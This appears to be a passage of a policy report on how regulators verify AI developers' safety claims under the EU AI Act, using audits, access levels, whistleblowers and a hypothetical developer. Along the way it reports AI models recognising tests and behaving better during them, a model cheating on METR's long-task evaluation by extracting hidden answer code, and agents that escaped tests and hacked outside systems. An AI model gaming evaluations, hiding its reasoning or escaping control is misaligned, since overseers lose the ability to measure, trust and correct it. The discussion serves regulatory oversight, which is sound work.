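Heavy fines may make companies more defensive. If any wrong word can cost millions, lawyers will write the answers and engineers will stop talking freely to officials. After the Sigma-Aldrich decision, the law firm A&L Goodbody's *€7.5m fine for providing misleading/incorrect information during EU merger control procedure* advised companies that "caution should be the watchword". Some companies will respond by checking that nothing is missing, but others may submit thousands of pages of documents and qualify every sentence. The laboratory experiments on complicated reports suggest that readers do badly with honest but complicated answers like these.

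Sigma-Aldrich was already wording its answers carefully before the Commission had used its power to impose heavy fines for false information. In June 2015 the Commission asked whether the company had any research agreements with third parties related to solvents and inorganics. The company was developing iCap under such an agreement, but it replied that it had no "formal" agreements for its "current" products. Vande Walle describes how, after an evening call that included specialist lawyers, the company apparently decided to class iCap as packaging research and to answer only about product research, without telling the Commission about the distinction. It chose this wording because it feared losing iCap, so a smaller fine for false answers would hardly have made it more open.

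American perjury law might have tolerated such answers. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a witness does not commit perjury by giving a reply that is literally true but misleading. The Commission rejected that defence, and Vande Walle thinks this helps companies that answer openly, since evasive competitors no longer gain an advantage. Suppose an AI regulator asked Norbridge whether any test had shown its model helping with pathogens. Under the Commission's standard, Norbridge could not answer that "the current release has failed no formal evaluation" if an earlier version of the same model had given real help in an informal test.

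Claims of lawyer-client confidentiality can also slow the investigation of a false answer. Merck and Sigma-Aldrich at first claimed that 43,000 documents were wholly or partly confidential communications with their lawyers, but later reduced this to 7,980. Sigma-Aldrich presented the reduction as cooperation, while the Commission saw it as a retreat from a claim that was far too broad.

A regulator can make developers less defensive by defining its terms, asking for raw test results instead of descriptions, and requiring developers to point out any limits they have placed on their answers. It can let engineers talk informally and give the company a week afterwards to correct what they said without a penalty. It can also reserve the heaviest fines for deliberate falsehoods. A modest fine for carelessness still gives a developer a reason to check its answers, and makes it less afraid to correct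 them than a heavy fine would.

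## How regulators check what a developer submits about an AI model

A fine for false answers deters a developer only if the regulator is likely to find the lie. Customers won't report a hidden pathogen test, so the regulator has to check for itself. A law that attaches consequences to unverified information must define what counts as verification. Trade law lets the Commerce Department use other facts when it cannot verify an exporter's answer, but if an AI law simply copied this rule, the regulator could apply it to almost any claim about a model's safety.

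Suppose Norbridge reports that its new model completed 5% of the pathogen tasks. The regulator might want to confirm any of these claims:

- The test logs really show 5%.
- Norbridge tested the version it plans to release.
- Norbridge ran no other tests with worse results.
- A determined user could not get much more out of the model than the test did.

A regulator can easily compare a developer's report with the logs. Finding a test that the developer didn't report is much harder, and perhaps nobody can establish what a determined user could achieve with the model. The law should therefore specify which claims a developer must make it possible to check.

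### Records, visits and samples

Inspectors usually start with records that the firm made for its own purposes, such as the invoices and production orders that Commerce wanted from Hung Vuong. Falsifying these consistently is harder than writing a misleading report. At an AI developer, such records include automatic computer logs, bills for computing power and the messages engineers sent each other when the test results came in. On a site visit, inspectors can choose which files to open and can question the people who ran the tests.

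Regulators can rarely read everything a developer submits, so they take samples. If Norbridge made 1,000 test attempts and altered the records of 20, an inspector who reads 50 records at random has about a 64% chance of seeing at least one altered record. Reading 100 raises the chance to 88%. But if Norbridge altered only one record, an inspector who reads 100 has a 10% chance of seeing it.

Sampling Norbridge's records won't reveal a test that Norbridge left out of them. To find one, the inspector has to start from a source that covers all the company's work, such as the log of jobs its computers ran, then pick some jobs at random and ask for the results of each.

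### When an audit is worth its cost

Checking costs money, and economists have studied when it is worth paying for. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) considered cases where one party can see another's income only if somebody pays for an audit, such as when a firm borrows from an investor. Under his assumptions, the best contract resembles an ordinary loan. The firm pays a fixed sum and is audited only if it says that it did too badly to pay in full.

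The payment has to be fixed because nobody audits the firm's claims about its profits. If the payment depended on those claims, the firm would always report whatever profits led to the smallest payment.

For a safety regulator, the full set of safeguards could serve as the equivalent of the fixed sum. A developer that accepts them has little reason to exaggerate its model's danger, so the regulator can usually believe a report of high risk without an audit. It can reserve audits for developers that claim a low risk and want lighter treatment. The exception is a model so dangerous that even the full safeguards are inadequate, because its developer might accept them to avoid a closer look.

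Townsend also showed that random audits can do better than auditing every claim of bad results, because the threat of an audit can be enough to keep the firm honest and fewer audits cost less. He acknowledged that this weakened his main result, and noted that tax authorities and bank inspectors already audit partly at random.

His model assumes that an audit always reveals the truth. In the earlier example, with the fine capped at €600 million, the regulator had to catch at least 45% of lies to deter Norbridge. If audits expose every lie, a 46% chance of an audit is enough. If they expose half, the chance has to be 91%. If they expose only 40%, the regulator cannot deter Norbridge even by auditing it every time.

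### Choosing which firms to audit

When there are many firms, the regulator also has to decide which reports to check. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) models an authority that announces how often it will audit each kind of report. The firms then choose what to report. When more than one stable pattern of reporting is possible, the model assumes the one that is worst for the authority.

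Suppose 100 small developers each have a high-, medium- or low-risk model. Safeguards cost more for riskier models, so an honest developer earns €1 million from a high-risk model, €2 million from a medium-risk one and €3 million from a low-risk one. A dishonest developer earns the profit of the class it claims, minus a penalty if an audit exposes it. The table gives the chance of an audit at which a high-risk developer expects to earn the same whether it lies or is honest. The authority has to audit slightly more often than that to be sure of deterring it from lying.

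| Class the developer reports | Profit before any penalty | Chance of an audit, with a €4m penalty | Chance of an audit, with an €8m penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | €1m | 0% | 0% |
| Medium risk | €2m | 25% | 12.5% |
| Low risk | €3m | 50% | 25% |

As in Townsend's model, the most profitable claims need the most checking. Doubling the penalty halves the number of audits needed, so an authority with a small staff can compensate with larger fines if the law allows them. Das and colleagues also found that when audits are too rare, all firms below a certain threshold lie, while those above it tell the truth. The firms below it are those with the most to gain from lying, here the developers of the riskiest models.

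An authority that can afford too few audits may fail to deter any false claims. With 25 audits and a €4 million penalty, all 100 developers might claim low risk. Each then has a 25% chance of an audit, so a false claim is worth €3 million − (0.25 × €4 million) = €2 million on average. A high-risk developer earns twice as much as it would by being honest, and a medium-risk one earns the same either way. Each additional false claim lowers the other developers' chance of an audit, because the authority has to spread the same number of audits over more claims of low risk.

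In some of the simulations, the best policy tolerates false reports because preventing them would cost more than the false reports themselves. This may be reasonable for welfare claims, one of the paper's examples, but it is hard to accept when a false report concerns a pathogen.

Das and colleagues assume in their model that there are so many firms that one firm's report does not affect the overall pattern, and that audits always expose a false report. They leave small groups and unreliable audits to future research. A regulator of the largest AI developers has to deal with both. If there are only six developers, the regulator can audit them all, so which ones it audits matters less than how much each audit can reveal.

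### Cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen and its subsidiaries sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that detected the official emissions test and turned the emission controls fully on only during it. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides in normal driving. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* reports that the software recognised the test from steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running.

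Manufacturers had to certify to the EPA that their vehicles met the standards. The agency itself tested only a few dozen cars a year, and neither its tests nor the manufacturers' own checks on cars in use revealed a problem. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, then commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to test a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, including on the road. Their analysis raised questions about the Volkswagens. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* dates the analysis to 2014, and CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* says it led the federal and Californian regulators to the software.

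The EPA formally accused Volkswagen in September 2015 of using software to cheat emissions tests, and announced a week later that it would start screening cars for such software. In January 2017, the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

Volkswagen's cars did produce low emissions in the laboratory, so an inspector would have found that the certificates matched the laboratory records, and repeating the official test would have given the same result. The researchers found the discrepancy by measuring the cars in conditions that the software did not treat as a test. They didn't need Volkswagen's permission, because anyone can get a car and drive it. Outsiders can do something similar with a released AI model, but not with one that a company uses only internally.

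AI models may also behave differently during testing, even if nobody programmed them to. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can undermine a simple safety argument, using a hypothetical coding assistant with a 50% chance of being unsafe. An unsafe assistant would write insecure code in 1% of tasks. If the assistant passes 1,000 tests, the chance that it is unsafe falls below 1 in 20,000. But this calculation assumes that it behaves the same way in tests and in use. If an unsafe assistant can recognise tests and writes secure code in all of them, the chance is still 50% after 1,000 passes.

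### What each kind of access can confirm

How much a regulator can verify depends on what the developer lets it see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the access that independent auditors would need, and most of it would be equally useful to a regulator.

| Access | What it can confirm | What the regulator may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Whether the developer's account is consistent with its stated policies | Whether staff did what the documents describe |
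| Queries to the model | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that only skilled, persistent users can bring out |
| Internal settings, such as switching off filters | What the model could do if its safeguards failed | Whether the model performs worse in tests than it could |
| Weights, the numbers that the model learned in training | What the model can do after further training, and possible signs that it is underperforming | Other models that the developer has not mentioned |
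| Staff | How the company makes decisions in practice | Anything the staff don't know or won't say |
| Logs and records of computer use | Selective reporting, hidden tests and large undisclosed training runs | Forged records, or work on computers that the records do not cover |

To find out whether Norbridge left a bad test out of its report, the regulator would need to check the company's logs or interview its staff. With access to the weights, the regulator could run its own test, but the result would not show what Norbridge already knew. Calloway reported everything but cannot prove that its low score is meaningful. Its logs add little, so the regulator needs to experiment with the model itself.

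Developers have good reason to protect a model's weights, because a thief could run the model without its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the developer's premises or use monitored devices. Software can also let auditors test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

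### What the AI Office can ask for

*Article 92* of the AI Act, as reproduced by the European Commission, lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the provider is complying with the Act, if documents and answers do not show whether it is. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the panel of independent scientists. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

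The Commission may request access to the model through an API, an interface for sending it queries, or through other technical means, including the source code. The request must state the reasons for it, a deadline and the fines for refusing. Before the Commission requests access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. This could help the office learn which tests exist before it decides what to ask for.

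*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, adds the practical details. Under Article 2, the European Commission can ask for the model's weights, the computers that run it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. It can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also set a minimum response speed, which would stop Norbridge from technically complying while answering queries too slowly for a proper test. Providers must not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation.

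Article 2 also allows the Commission to make the provider switch off any logging of the Commission's use of the model, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. If Norbridge could read the Commission's questions, it could train the model to refuse those questions but not similar ones. It would also learn how the Commission tests, which would help it prepare for the next evaluation. With logging off, the Commission should keep complete records of its own, because they may be the only evidence if the two sides later disagree about what the model did.

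The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. Article 3 requires it to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the expert has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. A strict ban might leave few candidates, since many people who know how to test leading models learned by working with developers. Experts must declare their interests, protect confidential information and stay independent throughout the appointment. A provider can object to an expert, giving reasons, and the Commission can end the appointment.

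Under Article 4, the Commission normally chooses experts through an open call, and it can keep a standing list for later evaluations. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, which would save time if a release were only weeks away.

These powers cover most of the access in the table, but neither Article 92 nor Articles 2 to 4 expressly provide for interviews with the provider's staff. The powers also concern access to the model more than to the history of its testing. To find a test that Norbridge never mentioned, the AI Office would have to rely mainly on its separate power to demand documents.

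### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how thoroughly a claim was checked, since readers can't tell this from the word "verified" alone.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
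| 2. Moderate | Months | Negligence, and selective reporting of good results | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has anticipated | Several million dollars a year |

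At level 1, auditors mostly take the company's word for what they can't see. At level 2, they repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model they are examining is the one in use. At level 3, they can examine any part of the company. At level 4, several independent teams make unannounced inspections and check the hardware for tampering.

The paper recommends level 1 for leading AI developers in general and, as a near-term goal, level 2 for the most advanced. In January 2026 it judged that auditors could already work at level 1 and might reach level 2 by the middle of the year. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible, but might become so in 2027 if companies and governments invested soon. These dates and the costs are rough estimates. Several of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, and could benefit from more demand for audits.

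The audit levels the paper recommends for now are better at finding mistakes than lies. If Norbridge is careless, level 2 auditors may well notice. But if it runs the damaging test on a separate system and doesn't tell them, they will probably miss it. A statute that requires "independent verification" without specifying a level could therefore let a dishonest developer obtain a certificate that makes its false answer more convincing.

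Auditors can also misjudge a company even when they assess one of its models correctly. A developer may have a well-protected public model and a riskier one that only its staff use. The developer may also change a model's filters or give it new tools the week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that findings should state the conditions on which they depend and lapse when those conditions change. A regulator could apply the same rule to a developer's exemption from safeguards.

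Governments may struggle to afford the higher levels. At an assumed $3 million a year each, auditing six developers at level 3 would cost $18 million, nearly twice the American AI Safety Institute's 2024 budget. The developers could easily pay, but auditors who depend on developers for income may be reluctant to upset them. At level 3, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay.

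### One model, three scores

An evaluator with good access and a cooperative developer may still not get a clear answer. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol performs long software tasks. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought, the working a model writes out before it answers.

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this length is the time a person would need, not how long the model runs. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

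METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Sol's overall score depended on how METR scored such attempts.

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
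| As success | More than 270 hours | None given; beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. An attempt in which the model cheated doesn't show whether it could have done the task properly. Excluding those attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

Suppose a law required stricter safeguards for models with a time horizon above 40 hours. Sol would be exempt if cheating counted as failure, but covered under either of the other scoring methods. A regulator that wanted the worst figure supported by evidence might choose 270 hours, but METR warns against relying on it. OpenAI could prefer 11.3 hours without hiding anything, since METR's standard method produces that figure. A legislator can avoid part of this dispute by setting the scoring rule in advance, but no scoring rule can show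 how the model would have performed without cheating.

METR, an independent evaluator, still concluded that Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, but it also had to rely on other test scores that OpenAI, Sol's developer, had shared.

METR's evaluators also worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve their published account. METR says this review did not change its conclusions. But it says OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The agreement would be relevant under Article 3 if the Commission wanted to appoint METR as an expert within the following year.

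METR was partly reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse misbehavior. If a later model misbehaved much less, it might be safer or better at avoiding detection. METR argues that a traditional evaluation before release cannot determine which, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Reports from insiders

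An engineer at Norbridge may know about a test that isn't in any document the regulator has seen. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a channel the AI Office has set up for reporting such information. Employees, contractors and others with a professional connection to a provider can report through a secure inbox in any EU language, and the office can send them follow-up questions without learning who they are.

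Companies that build products on somebody else's model can complain separately if they suspect that its provider has broken the rules. They have to identify themselves and give reasons, so a company that depends on Norbridge's model may hesitate. The public can use a general complaints form, but it does not cover the duties of providers of general-purpose models. The whistleblower channel is therefore the most useful for reporting a concealed pathogen test.

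Insiders can make lying riskier even if they rarely report it. Suppose an audit has a 30% chance of exposing Norbridge's lie, and an insider has an independent 25% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of these happens is 1 − (0.70 × 0.75), or 47.5%. This is just above the 45% needed to deter Norbridge, although neither would be enough alone.

Anonymity protects an engineer less if only three people knew about the test they reported, because the company may guess who it was. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for whistleblowers and rewards for useful reports. Rewards may encourage people to come forward despite the risk to their careers, but may also attract weak or malicious accusations. A regulator should therefore treat a report as a reason to look for a particular log or question a particular team, not as proof.

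### When an unverifiable answer should count against the developer

A regulator that cannot verify a developer's answer has to decide what safeguards to require and whether to penalize or suspect the developer. It can make these decisions separately, as American trade law does with missing evidence and an exporter's failure to cooperate. A developer that wants lighter safeguards should have to support its claim with evidence that somebody can check. If it can't, the ordinary safeguards stay in place, but this alone is no reason to fine the developer or assume it is hiding something.

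If a developer prevents a check, the regulator should count that against it. Norbridge, for example, might refuse access without a good reason, delete logs it was legally required to keep, or give the regulator a different version from the one it plans to release. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw adverse inferences from an unjustified refusal, with a fair procedure for resolving disputes. They cite accounting standards as precedents, but those standards are milder than their proposal. A financial auditor who cannot get enough evidence normally qualifies the opinion or declines to give one, rather than assuming that the accounts are false.

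As in court, a regulator should infer only what the missing evidence could have shown. If a developer withholds pathogen logs, for example, the regulator cannot infer from this whether the model can break into computers.

If a respected evaluator gets three different answers, as happened to OpenAI with Sol, an adverse inference against the developer would be as unfair as one against Calloway. A developer also should not be blamed if the regulator lacks the staff to use the access it has received, or if another government's export controls delay the test. A regulator that is responsible for the delay should have a deadline. Otherwise, it could keep a developer under strict safeguards indefinitely by never starting the evaluation.

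Refusals on security grounds are harder to judge. If Norbridge won't send a copy of its weights but offers the regulator full use of the model in a secure room, the regulator can infer little from the refusal about what the test would find. The refusal becomes suspicious if Norbridge rejects every arrangement under which the regulator could do the necessary work.

A developer can also make its model harder to check long before a regulator asks about it. METR approves of OpenAI's practice of not training its models against their chain of thought, because such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions there. If a developer abandoned this practice, its model's written reasoning might look reassuring but be weaker evidence. The regulator could still refuse to rely on that reasoning, but it could count the loss of evidence against the developer only if the law had required developers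 to preserve such evidence.

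## What AI laws now do when a developer is silent or wrong

Under the AI laws of the EU, California and New York, the main penalty for a missing or false answer is a fine. The European Commission can also test the model and, in serious cases, take it off the market. None of these laws expressly lets a regulator fill a gap in the information by assuming the worst result the evidence supports, which the US Commerce Department does with exporters.

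### From a question to a fine

The Commission starts informally. The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its first tool of choice, and keeps its formal powers for cases in which talking isn't enough. Those powers form a rough sequence:

1. *Request (Article 91).* The Commission asks for the documents that the AI Act obliges a provider to draw up, or for any other information it needs to assess compliance.
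2. *Evaluation (Article 92).* If the answers do not settle the matter, it tests the model.
3. *Measures (Article 93).* It asks the provider to comply, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. *Fine (Article 101).* The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes.

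According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, a provider that refuses to answer the Commission risks a fine for that alone, so the Commission doesn't have to test the model first.

Under *Article 91*, a request from the European Commission has to state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Norbridge's lawyers may send the reply, but Norbridge remains fully responsible for it. The Commission can ask for "any additional information", which is useful when Norbridge has provided only two pages of averages, because the one bad pathogen test may not appear in its official documentation. But the Commission has to specify what it wants. Norbridge could answer a request for "your evaluation results" with the averages, but if the Commission asked for a list of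 every pathogen test since training began, leaving one out would make the answer false.

Article 93 is harder to use against a silent developer because the Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if the Commission's own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". An unanswered letter does not meet that requirement. If the provider offers during talks to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and take no further action.

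Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for ignoring a request, answering it falsely, refusing access to the model and breaking the Act's safety duties. The Commission can still fine a lie more heavily than silence, because it has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of each breach, but a developer deciding today whether to stay silent can't tell how large the difference will be. The €15 million limit applies to developers with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in principle owe 30% of it.

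### Small defaults in the procedural rules

The Implementing Regulation that the European Commission adopted in July 2026 attaches its own consequences to several kinds of failure.

| What goes wrong | What follows | How the provider can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Its reply to the Commission's preliminary findings arrives late (Article 7) | The Commission may ignore the reply | Ask for more time, with reasons, before the deadline |
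| It claims that information is secret but does not justify the claim (Article 9) | The Commission may treat the information as not confidential | Justify the claim for each document |
| It sends a file that is unusable, contains malware or has an unverifiable signature (Article 14) | The file counts as not received | Correct the problem after the Commission reports it |
| The Commission closes a case on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information (Article 6) | The Commission may reopen the case | Supply complete and correct information |
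| There appears to be a breach, and an urgent risk of serious damage (Article 5) | The Commission may order interim measures, including keeping the model off the market | Show that there is no apparent breach or no urgent risk |

Preliminary findings are the Commission's provisional case against a provider. The provider gets at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages. The page limit makes it harder to hide a weak defence in a long reply, although annexes don't count towards it if they contain only evidence and are proportionate.

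If Norbridge sends a favourable test after the deadline, the Commission may decide without it, so Norbridge has a reason to send good evidence on time. This gives Norbridge no reason to send an unfavourable test, which it would prefer the Commission to ignore.

The rule on secrecy is the clearest default inference in the regulation. If Norbridge marks 400 pages of test logs as confidential without explanation, the Commission can set a deadline for it to justify the claim document by document and provide a redacted version. If Norbridge does neither, the Commission may assume the logs contain no secrets and, for instance, quote them in a published decision. This is a well-designed penalty default that poses little risk to an honest developer. Norbridge knows better than anyone why a passage is sensitive, it can easily explain this, and the worst outcome results from its own failure to do so.

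Article 14 covers unusable answers, such as a file that nobody can open. If Norbridge sends one on the last day, the Commission has to tell it about the problem and allow a reasonable time to fix it before treating the deadline as missed. Commerce similarly has to notify exporters about deficient answers.

The Commission can reopen a case it closed because Norbridge lied, but its power to fine the company for the lie generally expires after five years. That period starts when Norbridge gives the false answer, even if nobody discovers the lie until later. If the conduct is continuous, the period starts on the day it stops. Each new investigative step restarts the five years, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court. If a former employee reveals the lie six years after the Commission's last step, the Commission can reopen the case, but it may be too late to fine Norbridge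 for the false answer.

### Whether this adds up to a facts-available rule

The AI Act does not stop the Commission from filling a gap with other evidence, such as its own tests, reports from insiders or the results of similar models. But it does not expressly allow the Commission to treat a provider's refusal to answer as a reason to prefer the unfavourable reading.

That omission probably matters in court. EU lawmakers included such a rule in the Foreign Subsidies Regulation in 2022 but not in the AI Act two years later, so a provider's lawyers could argue that the omission was deliberate. The Commission could reply that an authority may always weigh an unexplained gap along with the rest of the evidence. That argument might support a modest inference when other evidence points the same way, but it is unlikely to justify a finding based on silence alone.

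The Act's duties to keep records do some of the same work. Article 53 requires providers to document how they tested a model and what they found, and Article 55 requires those with the most advanced models to evaluate them and to document attempts to make them misbehave. The effect differs for the three hypothetical developers:

- Eastmoor never ran a pathogen test. If a proper evaluation should have included one, it has broken Article 55, and the Commission doesn't need to infer anything about the result.
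- Norbridge has the results and withholds them. It has failed to answer a request, whatever the results show.
- Calloway tested carefully and sent everything. It has done what these provisions require, even though nobody can confirm its low score.

This is a sensible way to divide them. But in the first two cases, the Commission can fine the developer for a breach and still not know whether the model can help someone make a pathogen.

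The Commission also has little time. If it sends its request on 1 March and hears nothing by the end of the month, it has about 30 days before Norbridge's release. To evaluate the model, it has to consult the AI Board, adopt a decision, get access and run the tests. To impose a fine, it has to issue preliminary findings and give Norbridge at least another 21 days to reply. Only interim measures could realistically be in place by 1 May to keep the model off the market.

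To order temporary measures, the Commission needs a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning that a breach appears likely at first sight. Norbridge's silence may be enough for that, because Article 91 obliges it to answer. The Commission must also show an urgent risk of serious damage, which silence alone doesn't establish. As evidence of that risk, it could cite the three comparable models that completed 10, 20 and 40 percent of the pathogen tasks. If a court accepted the 40 percent figure as sufficient because Norbridge had refused to supply its own, the Commission would have something close to a facts-available rule, though only for temporary measures. It would be unwise to design a law around this argument, because it depends on how the courts might read Article 5.

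### The first requests

Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, dates the first requests under Article 91 to 24 August 2026. Mondaq gives 29 August, which must be too late. On 26 August, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) cited a Commission spokesman as saying that more than 30 companies had already been contacted.

One set of questions covered safety and security, testing by outside experts, and how providers monitor their models after release. The other covered copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in October that the first set had gone to about 10 companies and the second to about 20. Mondaq's figure of more than 30 companies for the copyright set alone is probably the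 total for both.

Mätzler reports that these requests were titled "Simple request for information". In EU merger law, a company does not have to answer a simple request. Mondaq describes the same arrangement for certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, including those a provider builds on its own model. For those systems, the office can either send a simple request or demand an answer by formal decision.

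Article 91, which covers the models themselves, makes no such distinction. The provider "shall supply the information requested", and this wording remains in the July consolidation of the Act, which includes the changes made by the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Virkkunen had also told the European Parliament that requests would "become mandatory" in August. The companies therefore had to answer, despite the title.

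If the Commission tries to fine a provider for silence, the provider might still argue that the word "simple" in the title led it to believe that a reply was optional. Article 91 doesn't help the Commission rebut this, since it requires the request to mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers but not the fine for giving no answer. The Commission could remove the doubt by changing the title and adding a sentence.

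According to Mondaq, the AI Office can also inspect a provider's premises and interview people about the AI systems under its direct supervision. If Norbridge sells a health assistant built on its own model, the office may be able to question engineers about the assistant in person. The office has no equivalent express power when it investigates only the model, where a concealed pathogen test would matter more.

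Along with the safety questions, the Commission sent companies guidance on how outside experts should test their models. Virkkunen explained that the models are now so advanced that assessing them takes a lot of expertise and time. The guidance should also make later enforcement easier, because a company that has been told what a proper outside evaluation involves will struggle to claim it didn't know. The same argument was part of the case against the fish producer Hung Vuong.

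### Questions about escaped agents

During the summer, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) broke out of tests at two developers. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, and that an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. A testing partner had set up Anthropic's test wrongly and given the model real internet access, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

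The scientific panel that advises the AI Office held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents of this kind, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The panel can ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its own work.

Accounts differ on when the Commission asked the two companies about the incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both. Constantin, who had not independently verified the Euronews report, cites it as saying that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent requests. Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, also dates the questions to October.

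Virkkunen herself gave a later date, and hers is the most direct account. She told reporters in Lisbon in November that on Friday 6 November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. In her speech of 14 October, she had mentioned only security, outside evaluation and monitoring, the subjects of the August requests. The October reports may therefore describe those requests, or an additional letter that she did not mention. KultureGeek reports that each company received two requests, which fits either explanation, and that the replies arrived on 24 November.

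The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models were involved and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. She added that these and other developers sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

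Her last remark makes the press reports harder to interpret. A regulator that reads about an incident in a newspaper may suspect the developer of hiding it, but the developer may not have noticed it. A penalty for late reporting would not help such a developer notice incidents sooner unless the law also required it to monitor its agents properly. Without that requirement, poor monitoring becomes an excuse for not reporting, just as not testing was an excuse for Eastmoor.

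On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would start the process that can lead to a fine, though the Commission could close the case without one. It would not mean that either company had broken the law.

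### Whether the Act applies during testing

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a defence regardless of their answers, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the agents escaped during tests. According to a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the Commission will not apply the rules during testing but considers that they apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face.

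Bloomberg's sources described a different reading, in which the incidents count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. KultureGeek points to Article 55, which covers risks from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. This reading would apply more broadly than the official's, because the breach would be the poor risk assessment, not the escape.

Some lawyers reject both readings and believe that the Act covers only models already on the market. The text offers some support for each view, and no court has settled the question. Under the official's reading, the Commission also faces a version of the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe. It has to show that an escaped agent affected the EU market, but the developers hold much of the evidence about where their agents went. The Commission's question about incidents in Europe is therefore partly about whether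 it has the authority to act.

The same uncertainty weakens the Commission's position before Norbridge releases its model. If the exemption covers everything Norbridge does until 1 May, the company might refuse to discuss its pathogen tests until the model is on sale. The Commission could reply that some duties must apply before release, because a provider that already knows its model will fall in the systemic-risk category has to notify the Commission before then. But a developer could still delay by raising an arguable objection, even if that objection eventually failed.

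### California and New York

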